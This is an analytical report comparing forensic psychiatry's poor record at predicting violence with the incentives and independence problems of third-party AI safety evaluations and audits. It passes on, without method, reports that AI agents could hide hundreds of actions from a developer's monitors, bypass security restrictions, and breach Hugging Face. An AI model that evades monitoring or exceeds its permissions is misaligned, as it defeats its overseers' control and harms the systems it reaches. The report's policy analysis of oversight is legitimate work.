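In April 1959, a New York court convicted Johnnie Baxstrom of assault and sentenced him to two and a half to three years in prison. A prison doctor later certified him as insane, and the state moved him to Dannemora, a secure hospital for prisoners, where it kept him after his sentence ended. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York's procedure for keeping him had denied him equal protection of the law.

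The decision affected nearly a thousand other patients. New York had held them in prisons and secure hospitals for an average of 14 years, and psychiatrists considered them among the most dangerous mental patients in the state. The state now had to transfer them to ordinary mental hospitals, and some later went home.

Henry Steadman reports in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that he and Joseph Cocozza followed 967 of the patients for four and a half years. Only 20% assaulted anyone in that time, even counting attacks that caused no injury, and only 24 patients went back to a secure hospital.

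This doesn't prove that psychiatrists were wrong when they first committed these patients. Many had reached middle age by 1966 and may have been more dangerous when they were younger. Some also remained in ordinary hospitals, where staff could restrain them. But New York was still holding all of them as dangerous in 1966, when most apparently were not.

The researchers also looked more closely at 98 patients who had returned to the community, of whom 14 behaved violently. Eleven of the 14 were under 50 and had a more serious criminal record, but so did 25 patients who did nothing violent. A state that used these two criteria to detain people would have made 28 mistakes, by confining those 25 and releasing three violent people. It would have made 14 if it had assumed that nobody would be violent. The criteria would probably do worse with new patients, because the researchers chose the cut-offs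 after seeing the results.

### Testing the psychiatrists' own predictions

The Baxstrom study tested a policy of confinement more than it tested individual psychiatrists. Steadman and Cocozza therefore turned to felony defendants in New York who were unfit for trial. Two court-appointed psychiatrists had examined them and classed some as dangerous and others as not. The researchers followed both groups for three years.

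Among those who returned to the community, police later arrested 14% of the "dangerous" group for a violent crime (13 of 96 people) and 16% of the "not dangerous" group (11 of 70). During their first stay in hospital, 42% of the "dangerous" group assaulted someone, compared with 36% of the other group. All the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference, and arrest records leave out violence the police never hear about. Even so, a court that used these predictions to decide whom to detain would have gained very little.

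The psychiatrists may have relied on the wrong factors. In 149 cases where they explained why they thought a defendant was dangerous, they cited delusions or impaired thinking in 56%, the current charge in 30% and a criminal history in only 10%. Among the Baxstrom patients, criminal history was one of the two best predictors of violence.

H. L. Kozol and colleagues were more optimistic about their work at a centre in Bridgewater, Massachusetts, whose patients were mostly convicted sex offenders. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each patient independently. They also reconstructed the patient's life from official records and from interviews with relatives, teachers and employers. Of the patients the team recommended for release, 8% committed another violent offence, compared with about 35% of 49 patients whom the team considered dangerous but who were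 free anyway.

Steadman objected that some of the second group had been free for about 13 months longer, which gave them more time to offend. Kozol had not reported how long most patients in either group had been free. The gap between the groups is large enough that the team may have had some skill, but nearly two out of three people it thought dangerous had no further recorded violent offence.

### Why the Supreme Court admitted the predictions anyway

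In its brief to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association called it an established fact that psychiatrists could not reliably predict violence over the long term. It estimated that two out of three such predictions were wrong. It added that psychiatrists had no special expertise in making them, and that a layperson with the relevant statistics could do at least as well.

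Texas had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murder. He had four earlier convictions, two for drug offences and two for illegally possessing firearms, but none for violence. James Grigson, a psychiatrist who had not examined him, put the chance that he would commit more violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury deliberated for an hour and gave the answers that led to a death sentence.

The Court did not dispute the Association's estimate, but it still allowed the testimony. It had already held that Texas juries could consider future dangerousness when deciding whether to impose a death sentence. The majority thought that if jurors could make such predictions, it made little sense to stop psychiatrists from doing so. It also feared that a ban would cast doubt on other decisions that depend on predictions, such as civil commitment. It noted that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always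 wrong, "only most of the time", and it trusted juries to recognise bad testimony after cross-examination and evidence from opposing experts.

The first argument leaves out how a doctor's testimony can affect a jury. Jurors who know they are guessing may be cautious, but a psychiatrist who claims certainty can make them more confident without making them more accurate. Justice Harry Blackmun made a similar point in dissent. He would have accepted such testimony in a lawsuit over money, but thought a decision about someone's life required greater reliability.

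The trial also gave little support to the majority's faith in opposing experts, because Barefoot called none. Texas law then offered poor defendants $500 towards investigation and expert testimony. The Court did not require states to provide a psychiatrist in such cases until *Ake*, two years later.

The majority in *Barefoot* was right that the law often has to rely on predictions, but this does not make the predictions accurate. The Court decided only that the Constitution did not forbid the testimony, not that the testimony was sound. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin, 2024) calls the ruling the most criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history.

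### Base rates

The Association's estimate means that most people whom psychiatrists call dangerous do not go on to be violent. This does not show that psychiatrists are merely guessing, because even a fairly good test produces many false alarms when the base rate, the proportion of people tested who are actually dangerous, is low.

Suppose examiners see 1,000 people, of whom 100 will be violent. Their test gives the right answer for 80% of the violent people and 80% of the harmless ones. It will flag 80 of the 100 violent people, but also 20% of the 900 harmless people, or 180. Of the 260 people it flags, only 80, or 31%, will be violent.

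If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of dangerous people the test catches and *t* the share of harmless people it clears, the share of flagged people who are dangerous is:

*bs* ÷ [*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*)]

The result depends heavily on the base rate, even when the test itself stays the same:

| Violent people per 1,000 | Violent people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are violent |
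|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The same arithmetic applies to any search for a rare danger, including a search for dangerous AI models.

The test in the example is still useful. It clears 740 people, of whom 20, or about 3%, will be violent. A flagged person is therefore more than ten times as likely to be violent as a cleared person. This comparison measures an examiner's skill better than the share of alarms that are false. The New York psychiatrists did badly by this measure, since the people they called dangerous were no more likely to be arrested for violence than the others.

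Whether a test is good enough also depends on what the state does with the result. A 31% chance of violence might justify regular visits from a social worker. But if the state detained everyone the test flags, it would confine 180 harmless people to stop 80 violent ones. Steadman contrasts this with the criminal law maxim that it is better to let 1,000 guilty people go free than to imprison one innocent person.

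One psychiatrist defended his profession's predictions by asking who could do better. Steadman replied that this was the wrong standard, because psychiatrists might be the best predictors available and still not be accurate enough to justify locking someone up.

### Have structured instruments done better?

Many examiners now use structured instruments, which score a person on a fixed list of risk factors. Some instruments turn the score directly into an estimate of risk, while others leave the final judgement to the examiner. *The predictive validity of the V-RISK-10 and BVC among involuntarily admitted patients* reports an emerging consensus that structured methods work better than unaided professional judgement.

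Seena Fazel and colleagues published a meta-analysis of these instruments in the *BMJ* in 2012, covering 73 samples and 24,827 people. Pistone (2012) responded in *A Critical Review of Research Methods Used in* that psychologists could predict violence better if they considered personality traits alongside other risk assessments.

Fazel also worked on a later review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), which looked only at people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. It covered 50 studies of 36 instruments, with 10,460 participants in 12 countries. Most of the studies reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an instrument gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later reoffends than to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect instrument 1.

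For violent reoffending, the pooled scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, so the instruments do better than chance but often rank a person who will not reoffend above one who will. The Static-99 had the lowest score, with an uncertainty range that extended down to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Nine studies also reported how often the instruments' predictions of violence were correct. Between 30% and 74% of the people the instruments flagged went on to reoffend violently, compared with 4% to 30% of those they cleared. These ranges are wide partly because the studies tested different instruments on different groups of people.

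The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate. Ogonah and colleagues estimate that about 12% of patients are reconvicted of a violent offence within two years of discharge. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an instrument with an AUC of 0.70 can be right about 65% of the time both for patients who are reconvicted and for those who aren't. Out of every 1,000 patients, it would flag 78 who would be reconvicted and 308 who would not, so only about 20% of its alarms would be correct. This rough calculation suggests that real instruments can do worse than the test in the worked example.

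These results may overstate or understate the instruments' accuracy, because 49 of the 50 studies had a high risk of bias. Only one study checked calibration, which is whether predicted risks match actual rates of reoffending (for example, whether 20% of people rated at a 20% risk reoffend). A court needs to know this when deciding whether someone is dangerous enough to detain. Most studies also counted only new convictions, so some people counted as false alarms may have committed violence that never led to a conviction.

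The most widely studied instrument, the HCR-20, covers a person's history, current mental state and plans for managing the risk. Its pooled score was 0.69, while the ten history questions alone scored 0.72. The difference is too small to show that the shorter version is better, but there is no sign that the other questions improved the predictions. Examiners can often answer the history questions from records. If records predict violence as well as a full assessment does, the state has less reason to compel an interview.

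It is also uncertain how effectively the instruments prevent reoffending, according to *Dangerousness Index in Forensic Psychiatric Examination*. A correct prediction protects people only if someone acts on it and the action works.

### The errors that nobody sees

In March 1974, an Albany newspaper published an editorial about four men who had passed through New York's mental hospitals. It listed two alleged murders, a suicide and a 20-minute outburst in court, all in less than a year. It argued that officials who could not recognise dangerous people before releasing them should not hold their jobs.

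In Steadman's account, the four cases look less like failed predictions, because psychiatrists had not necessarily predicted that either of the alleged killers would be safe. A judge had reluctantly released one of them because nobody could find the victims or witnesses of his earlier crime. The other had completed a prison sentence and spent two weeks in a hospital about a year before the killing.

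Newspapers could not have written a similar editorial about people the state had wrongly detained, because nobody could identify them. A harmless person in a locked hospital cannot show that he would have behaved well outside it. If he stays calm, the staff can credit the treatment or the locked doors. But when someone the state has released kills, everyone can identify the victim and the officials who approved the release.

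Examiners have a reason to exaggerate danger, in addition to any bias towards the side that hired them. In his *Barefoot* dissent, Blackmun cited research suggesting that psychiatrists overpredict violence partly because they fear blame for releasing the wrong person. They also have little opportunity to learn from wrongly predicting violence, since detention prevents them from discovering the mistake.

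The *Baxstrom* ruling exposed these hidden errors because it forced New York to transfer a whole group of patients, including those no psychiatrist would have wanted to be responsible for moving. If the Court had ruled otherwise, many of them would probably have stayed in secure hospitals, and officials could have kept believing that everyone who stayed was too dangerous to leave.

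## How can one tell who benefits from an AI evaluation?

The psychiatrists who kept patients in New York's secure hospitals had more to fear from releasing a dangerous person than from holding a harmless one. An AI evaluator may face the opposite pressure. If the developer pays for the evaluation, or decides whether to invite the evaluator back, the evaluator could lose its next job by raising a false alarm, while a danger it missed may never be discovered. An evaluation's stated purpose does little to show whom it serves, because almost everyone who proposes one expects it to protect the public.

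### Eight questions

The objections of forensic psychiatry's critics, together with the court cases, suggest eight questions for identifying the beneficiary, the party whose position an examination improves. The critics never offered a single test, and the list is new to this report and has no standing in law.

1. Who ordered the examination? Thomas Szasz pointed out that defendants almost never asked for the examination that supposedly helped them.
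2. Who pays? In the Murrie experiment, forensic experts gave higher risk scores when they believed that the prosecution had hired them.
3. Who chooses the examiner? When Pyotr Grigorenko's first examiners found him sane, the Soviet authorities sent him to others.
4. Who receives the report? The recipient can act on it, publish it or put it in a drawer.
5. What else may the recipient use it for? Texas used an examination of Ernest Smith's fitness for trial to argue for his execution.
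6. What do a pass and a fail each bring? If the same thing happens either way, the examination cannot protect anyone.
7. Who bears the cost of an error? The Baxstrom patients paid for their doctors' caution with years in secure hospitals.
8. Could the examined party decline without loss? Edward McNeil could not. A party that is free to decline but agrees anyway probably expects to gain something.

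Knowing who pays for an evaluation and who chooses the examiner shows where bias might come from. The questions about use, consequences and error matter even if the examiner is honest, because an accurate report can still help one party and harm another.

One can tell who benefits from an evaluation by comparing each party's position with what it would have been without the evaluation. Several parties can benefit at once. When an evaluator finds a fault and the developer repairs it, the developer avoids a scandal and other people avoid the harm, so a company's gain does not prove that the public loses. The comparison can identify who could benefit, but not anyone's motives. Only evidence from actual evaluations can show whether those parties did benefit.

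### Does it matter who pays and who chooses?

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission regular pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, much as an AI developer does when it hires an evaluator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for some of the plants.

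The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), whereas the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This cut mattered most to people living nearby, because honest reports alone would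 have done little for them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central pool, the random assignment or the repeat measurements. It also concerned something that a second team could measure again, whereas two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous. This makes it harder to catch an evaluator who shades a judgement in the client's favour. The effect may therefore differ in size for AI, but its direction fits what Murrie and colleagues found among forensic experts.

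New York City's law on hiring software gave the examined party another kind of control. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers who use automated tools to help select candidates must commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must also give applicants.

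Employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law, uses no such tool or has concluded that the law does not apply. An employer that dislikes its audit result has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply, so the published audits may be more favourable than the unpublished ones.

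Laws on frontier AI avoid some of this problem by using thresholds for revenue and computing power, which officials can check more easily than an employer's account of how it makes decisions. But most still let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competing for clients often gave approval with little scrutiny. They suggest that the money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy paid to an independent body.

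Insurers look attractive because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But they would care mainly about losses they had agreed to cover, and the losses from a catastrophe could far exceed any policy's limit. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a single approach, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

### What developers gain

A developer's most concrete gain is expert help in finding flaws. In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre found two new vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them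 with a method of hijacking the agent and succeeded in about half of its attempts.

OpenAI gained in a similar way from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring system between July 21 and August 11, 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Another flaw could have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

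An evaluation can also help a developer defend itself in court, where it can point to outsiders who have checked its work. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, shortly after California's attorney general sued it. The suit alleges 80 incidents involving a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had promised in September to admit outside evaluators, so the timing does not show that it arranged the assessments for its defence.

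Public trust also has financial value. The leading developers hope for trillion-dollar valuations when they go public, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An outsider's report could reassure investors or alarm them, depending on its findings. Brundage and colleagues warn that press coverage of safety problems may lead developers to hide information and assessors to soften their conclusions. A developer benefits most from an evaluation when it can control what becomes public.

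It is less certain whether large developers gain a barrier against smaller rivals. Brundage and colleagues accept that a startup unable to undergo even a basic audit might give up on launching a product. Costs could also rise if customers came to expect the level of auditing the richest companies can afford. In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture announced that each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

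Current laws mostly exempt small companies. Illinois's audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Anthropic's proposal has similar thresholds. Such a rule imposes costs on Anthropic that its smaller competitors avoid. The complaint that regulation gives large developers a "moat" would be stronger if legislators dropped the thresholds, or if governments and insurers began to ask every supplier for an audit.

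### What private evaluators gain

A law that requires audits guarantees auditors a market. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, another evaluator, about 15 to 20. If every frontier developer suddenly had to undergo a thorough audit, these organisations could not meet the demand, and auditors able to do the work could charge more.

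Official recognition is valuable to an evaluator even without a mandate. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator, which raised Scale's standing with potential clients. Developers could test their models with Scale and then decide whether the government saw the results. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities of their own.

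Some evidence suggests that money is not the motive. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Many of Brundage's coauthors on *Frontier AI Auditing* work for evaluators, yet the paper proposes rules that would limit what evaluators can earn. Auditing firms would have to keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid depending heavily on any one client. In other industries, the usual warning level is a single client providing 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues admit that this would be hard to meet in a field with so few clients.

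An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access, so it is not fully independent. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR (2026) explains that this review changed none of its conclusions, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

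METR and Redwood disclosed another effect of this dependence after they investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is unusually good evidence that examiners can come under pressure without threats or offers of money, since it comes from the examiners themselves and does them no credit.

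Evaluators can also have loyalties to people other than their clients. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. If the ties do influence METR, OpenAI has as much reason to worry as the public, because it is Anthropic's main rival and METR examines it too. Anyone asking who pays an evaluator therefore has to ask about its donors and personal connections as well as its clients.

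### What governments gain

A government with early access to the strongest models may find that one of them can break into a certain kind of network. It could warn the owners of such networks, but it could also use the knowledge against another country. The test results would be the same either way, so the public cannot tell which use a testing programme serves just from knowing that it exists.

Control over testing also gives governments leverage. Washington can use its ability to withhold access in dealing with allies as well as companies. The Trump administration lifted its block on sending new American models to Britain's AI Security Institute about a month after the White House accord, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

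The ChatGPT Agent case is evidence on the other side. CAISI used its access to find flaws that criminals might have exploited and told the developer about them, which helped the company and its users more than it helped the state. This case does not rule out CAISI using what it learns elsewhere for other purposes.

### When the public gains

Members of the public who could be harmed by other people's use of a model gain from an evaluation only if it changes what the developer releases or how it uses its models. For example, avoiding a model does not protect anyone from a biological weapon that someone else makes with its help. Customers can gain from a published evaluation even when the developer changes nothing, because they can avoid a product with a bad report, such as a chatbot that gives poor financial advice.

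SecureBio's examination of GPT-6.2 Astra passes this test, because it led OpenAI to correct the model before release. The ChatGPT Agent case is slightly weaker, because CAISI had early access but attacked the product when customers were already using it.

In other cases, outsiders cannot tell what changed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every flaw they found in the monitoring system for its working products, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The public may well have gained from this work, since a better monitoring system could prevent another breach, but it has only OpenAI's word that the flaws were repaired.

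An evaluation may also improve a developer's methods without affecting a release. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do with the models. Their advice led OpenAI to change its final testing process, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The change made the release decision better informed, but OpenAI might have made the same decision anyway.

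### Who lobbied for what

Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has been promoting its framework to federal and state lawmakers since June 2026. Anthropic's draft bill would let officials block releases, including Anthropic's own. A company that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to ask for that. However, the draft's rules on paying evaluators and on going to a judge both suit developers.

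OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends methods for testing frontier models, and OpenAI hopes it will inform emerging standards. OpenAI's staff know things about testing these models that few outsiders do, but their employer will also have to pass the tests.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. It also endorsed the bill that became Illinois's audit law. An institute that specialises in auditing will have more influence if audits become compulsory. The Trump administration, which can already pressure developers, has preferred to encourage "self-policing".

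So each party has tended to favour a design that suits it. Self-interest could explain this, but so could sincere belief, since people who think that audits prevent disasters, for example, are more likely to go into auditing. Lobbying is a good reason to read the details of a proposal closely, especially the parts about payment and publication, but not much of a reason to reject it.

### Regulatory capture

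Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences the rules, or the officials who apply them, to its own benefit. In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation normally works this way and that industries often seek to be regulated. An incumbent can gain from rules that its competitors find harder to meet, and it has more reason to follow the drafting closely than a voter who would gain a little from a better rule.

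AI evaluation is especially exposed to conflicts of interest because few people understand how to test frontier models, and most of them work for developers, for evaluators or for policy groups that supply staff to both. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement its frontier AI law, is an example. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the same law.

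The report discloses these moves, and none of them shows that anyone slanted the work. But an expert who may want a job at a frontier developer has a reason not to offend one. The law also depends on companies' expertise, since companies design their own risk management and public bodies then have to verify their claims. If those bodies cannot hire people who know as much as the companies do, they will tend to accept the companies' view of what is reasonable, even if nobody intends to favour them.

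Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods but recognise that long ones could exclude too many of the few qualified people. They suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks for an audit without leading it. They also say that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company, and that everyone else involved should disclose any shares they own. These rules are sensible, but they don't address auditors who hope the company will hire them later. Only a cooling-off period before auditors could join a company they had audited would discourage that.

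### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. On September 18, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its partner for this work.

Anthropic chose the evaluator and is paying it directly. AFP reports that the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Anthropic has acknowledged that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. It was also in talks with METR about a role that METR would fund itself.

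On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for such evaluators. They said frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or tie any reward to their findings. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that make the models. Whether this amounts to "other significant business" depends on contracts that outsiders have not seen.

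In its favour, Accenture is large enough to survive losing a single client, which a small evaluator may not be. It also has a reputation to protect in many other industries. But the big accounting firms had the same advantages and still approved accounts they should have questioned.

### Who decides what becomes public?

Amodei had also promised that embedded evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

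Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic can approve the reports of its best-known evaluator. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

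The companies have good reason to be cautious, since an evaluator who has seen one developer's training methods could take them to a rival. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure protects secrets, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single client. To judge the risk, a reader may also need information that the company regards as a trade secret.

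Who benefits depends largely on what the contract counts as confidential. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, anything an unreleased model produces is confidential, as is the evaluator's own work based on it, and publication requires written approval. A finding can become easier to publish once the model is on sale, but by then it is too late to influence the release. If the company uses a model only internally, the restriction may last much longer, although such a model can still do harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

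### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of November 16, 2026 were with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. It will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to the conditions quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

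Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. This is better than giving OpenAI a plain veto, because Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But if an employee describes a problem that left no written record, Apollo may still be unable to publish it.

The other agreements are narrower. Transluce has six weeks to study the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests, and cannot publish results about models that stay inside the company. METR will examine one large training run, a smaller task than it had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi says this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Judged by the eight questions,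 Goodfire's work is a service to the developer, though it could still be useful to others.

Critics compared the agreements with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

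Some of the critics have interests in the matter. Three worked on safety at OpenAI until it dismissed them, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The published terms still support the main points of the criticism, since OpenAI decides whom the assessors may freely talk to.

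thezvi makes what may be the most important objection, which is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor can work with complete honesty on the question it has been given while the developer keeps a more awkward one off the list.

### What independence would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026, before these disputes, but its standards address most of them. Besides the limits on shareholdings, consulting and dependence on one client, Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop around for the least demanding auditor. They also want auditors to choose their own methods and be free to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. A supervisory body, like the one the United States created for company auditors after the Enron scandal, could inspect audits and withdraw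 an auditor's credentials.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that forbidding payment by results is not enough. OpenAI already promises never to make a fee depend on the outcome, but an auditor may still believe that it will lose future work or access if its report is harsh. They therefore wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. The industry still had far to go in September, as Anthropic's decision to fund Accenture directly shows.

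Technical measures can remove some of the developer's control without changing who pays. MINT Research reports that in a recent pilot, Google DeepMind arranged for an evaluator to test a model without Google being able to see the test prompts. This prevents the developer from training its model to answer them, but the developer can still choose the evaluator and decide whether there will be another test.

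Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off that no contract fully removes. Embedded evaluators see much more than outside auditors, but they are few and close to the company, while outside auditors can be numerous and independent. A good system would probably use both, so that the outsiders could notice if the insiders had become too comfortable with the company.

### Four designs compared

In the table below, the EU column describes an evaluation by the European Commission's AI Office, not the testing that providers must do themselves. The last column is based on the draft SAFE AI Act.

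| Question | EU evaluation | Voluntary government testing | Evaluators paid by the developer | Government evaluators inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it? | The Commission | The government and the developer, by agreement | The developer | The state |
| Who pays? | Probably the Commission | Mainly the government | The developer | Probably the government |
| Who chooses the examiner? | The Commission | The government | The developer | The government |
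| Who receives the report? | The Commission | The government and the developer | The developer; the public may get an edited version | The government |
| What else may it serve? | Fines and other enforcement | National security and knowledge of foreign competitors | Product repairs, publicity, a defence in court | National security and leverage over the company |
| What does a pass bring? | The model stays on sale | Some official reassurance | Public trust | Permission to use or release the model |
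| What does a fail bring? | The Commission can demand changes or withdrawal | The developer decides | The developer decides | The government can block the model |
| Who bears the cost of an error? | The developer and its customers for a false alarm; the public for a missed danger | Mostly the public, for a missed danger | Mostly the public, for a missed danger | The developer and its customers for a false alarm; the public for a missed danger |
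| Could the developer decline without loss? | No | Legally yes, but it may lose goodwill | Yes, unless it has made a promise | No |

A developer that pays its evaluator also decides what to do about a bad result, and is the most likely to benefit from this arrangement. The public benefits when the developer takes the findings seriously, as OpenAI did with SecureBio's, but nothing requires it to.

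Under voluntary government testing, a developer doesn't control the examiner but still controls the consequences. Developers have kept agreeing to it, which suggests that they expect to benefit. But in June 2026 the US government showed that it could interrupt access to Anthropic's models, so developers may now also agree because they are afraid to refuse. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that they benefit.

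There is a stronger case that the public benefits from an evaluation by the AI Office, because a bad result can lead to the model's withdrawal and the developer has no say in who carries out the evaluation. Its main weakness is that it probably happens only after release, so people bear the risk until then. The Commission gains enforcement powers over foreign companies, but it has no army or intelligence service of its own that could use a model's offensive abilities.

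Placing government evaluators inside the company is the design with the most to offer the public, because they could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it. It also has the most to offer the state, because the same officials would see unreleased models, report to the government and help decide whether a company may sell its product. An administration that disliked a company could delay its product by requiring more tests. The public would then wait longer without being any safer, and might never know it, since the reports would go to the government.

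Lawmakers could borrow from Gujarat to improve any of these designs. They could have a public body randomly assign evaluators to developers, pay the evaluators from a levy on the industry, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. With so few developers and qualified evaluators, random assignment would keep producing the same pairs, and evaluators would know they would soon meet the same developer again. Keeping evaluators honest would therefore have to depend more on the second team's checks than it did in Gujarat.

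## Do AI evaluations give the protection claimed for them?

The case for mandatory evaluation assumes that examining a model before release protects the people it could harm. For that to happen, the evaluation must measure the danger and find something the developer missed. The finding must then change what the developer releases, and that change must prevent harm.

The chain fails if any link fails, so four fairly strong links can still give weak protection. If each link held 80% of the time once the earlier ones had held, evaluating a dangerous model would prevent harm only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Nobody knows the real percentages, but evaluations from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on each link.

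### Does the evaluation measure the danger?

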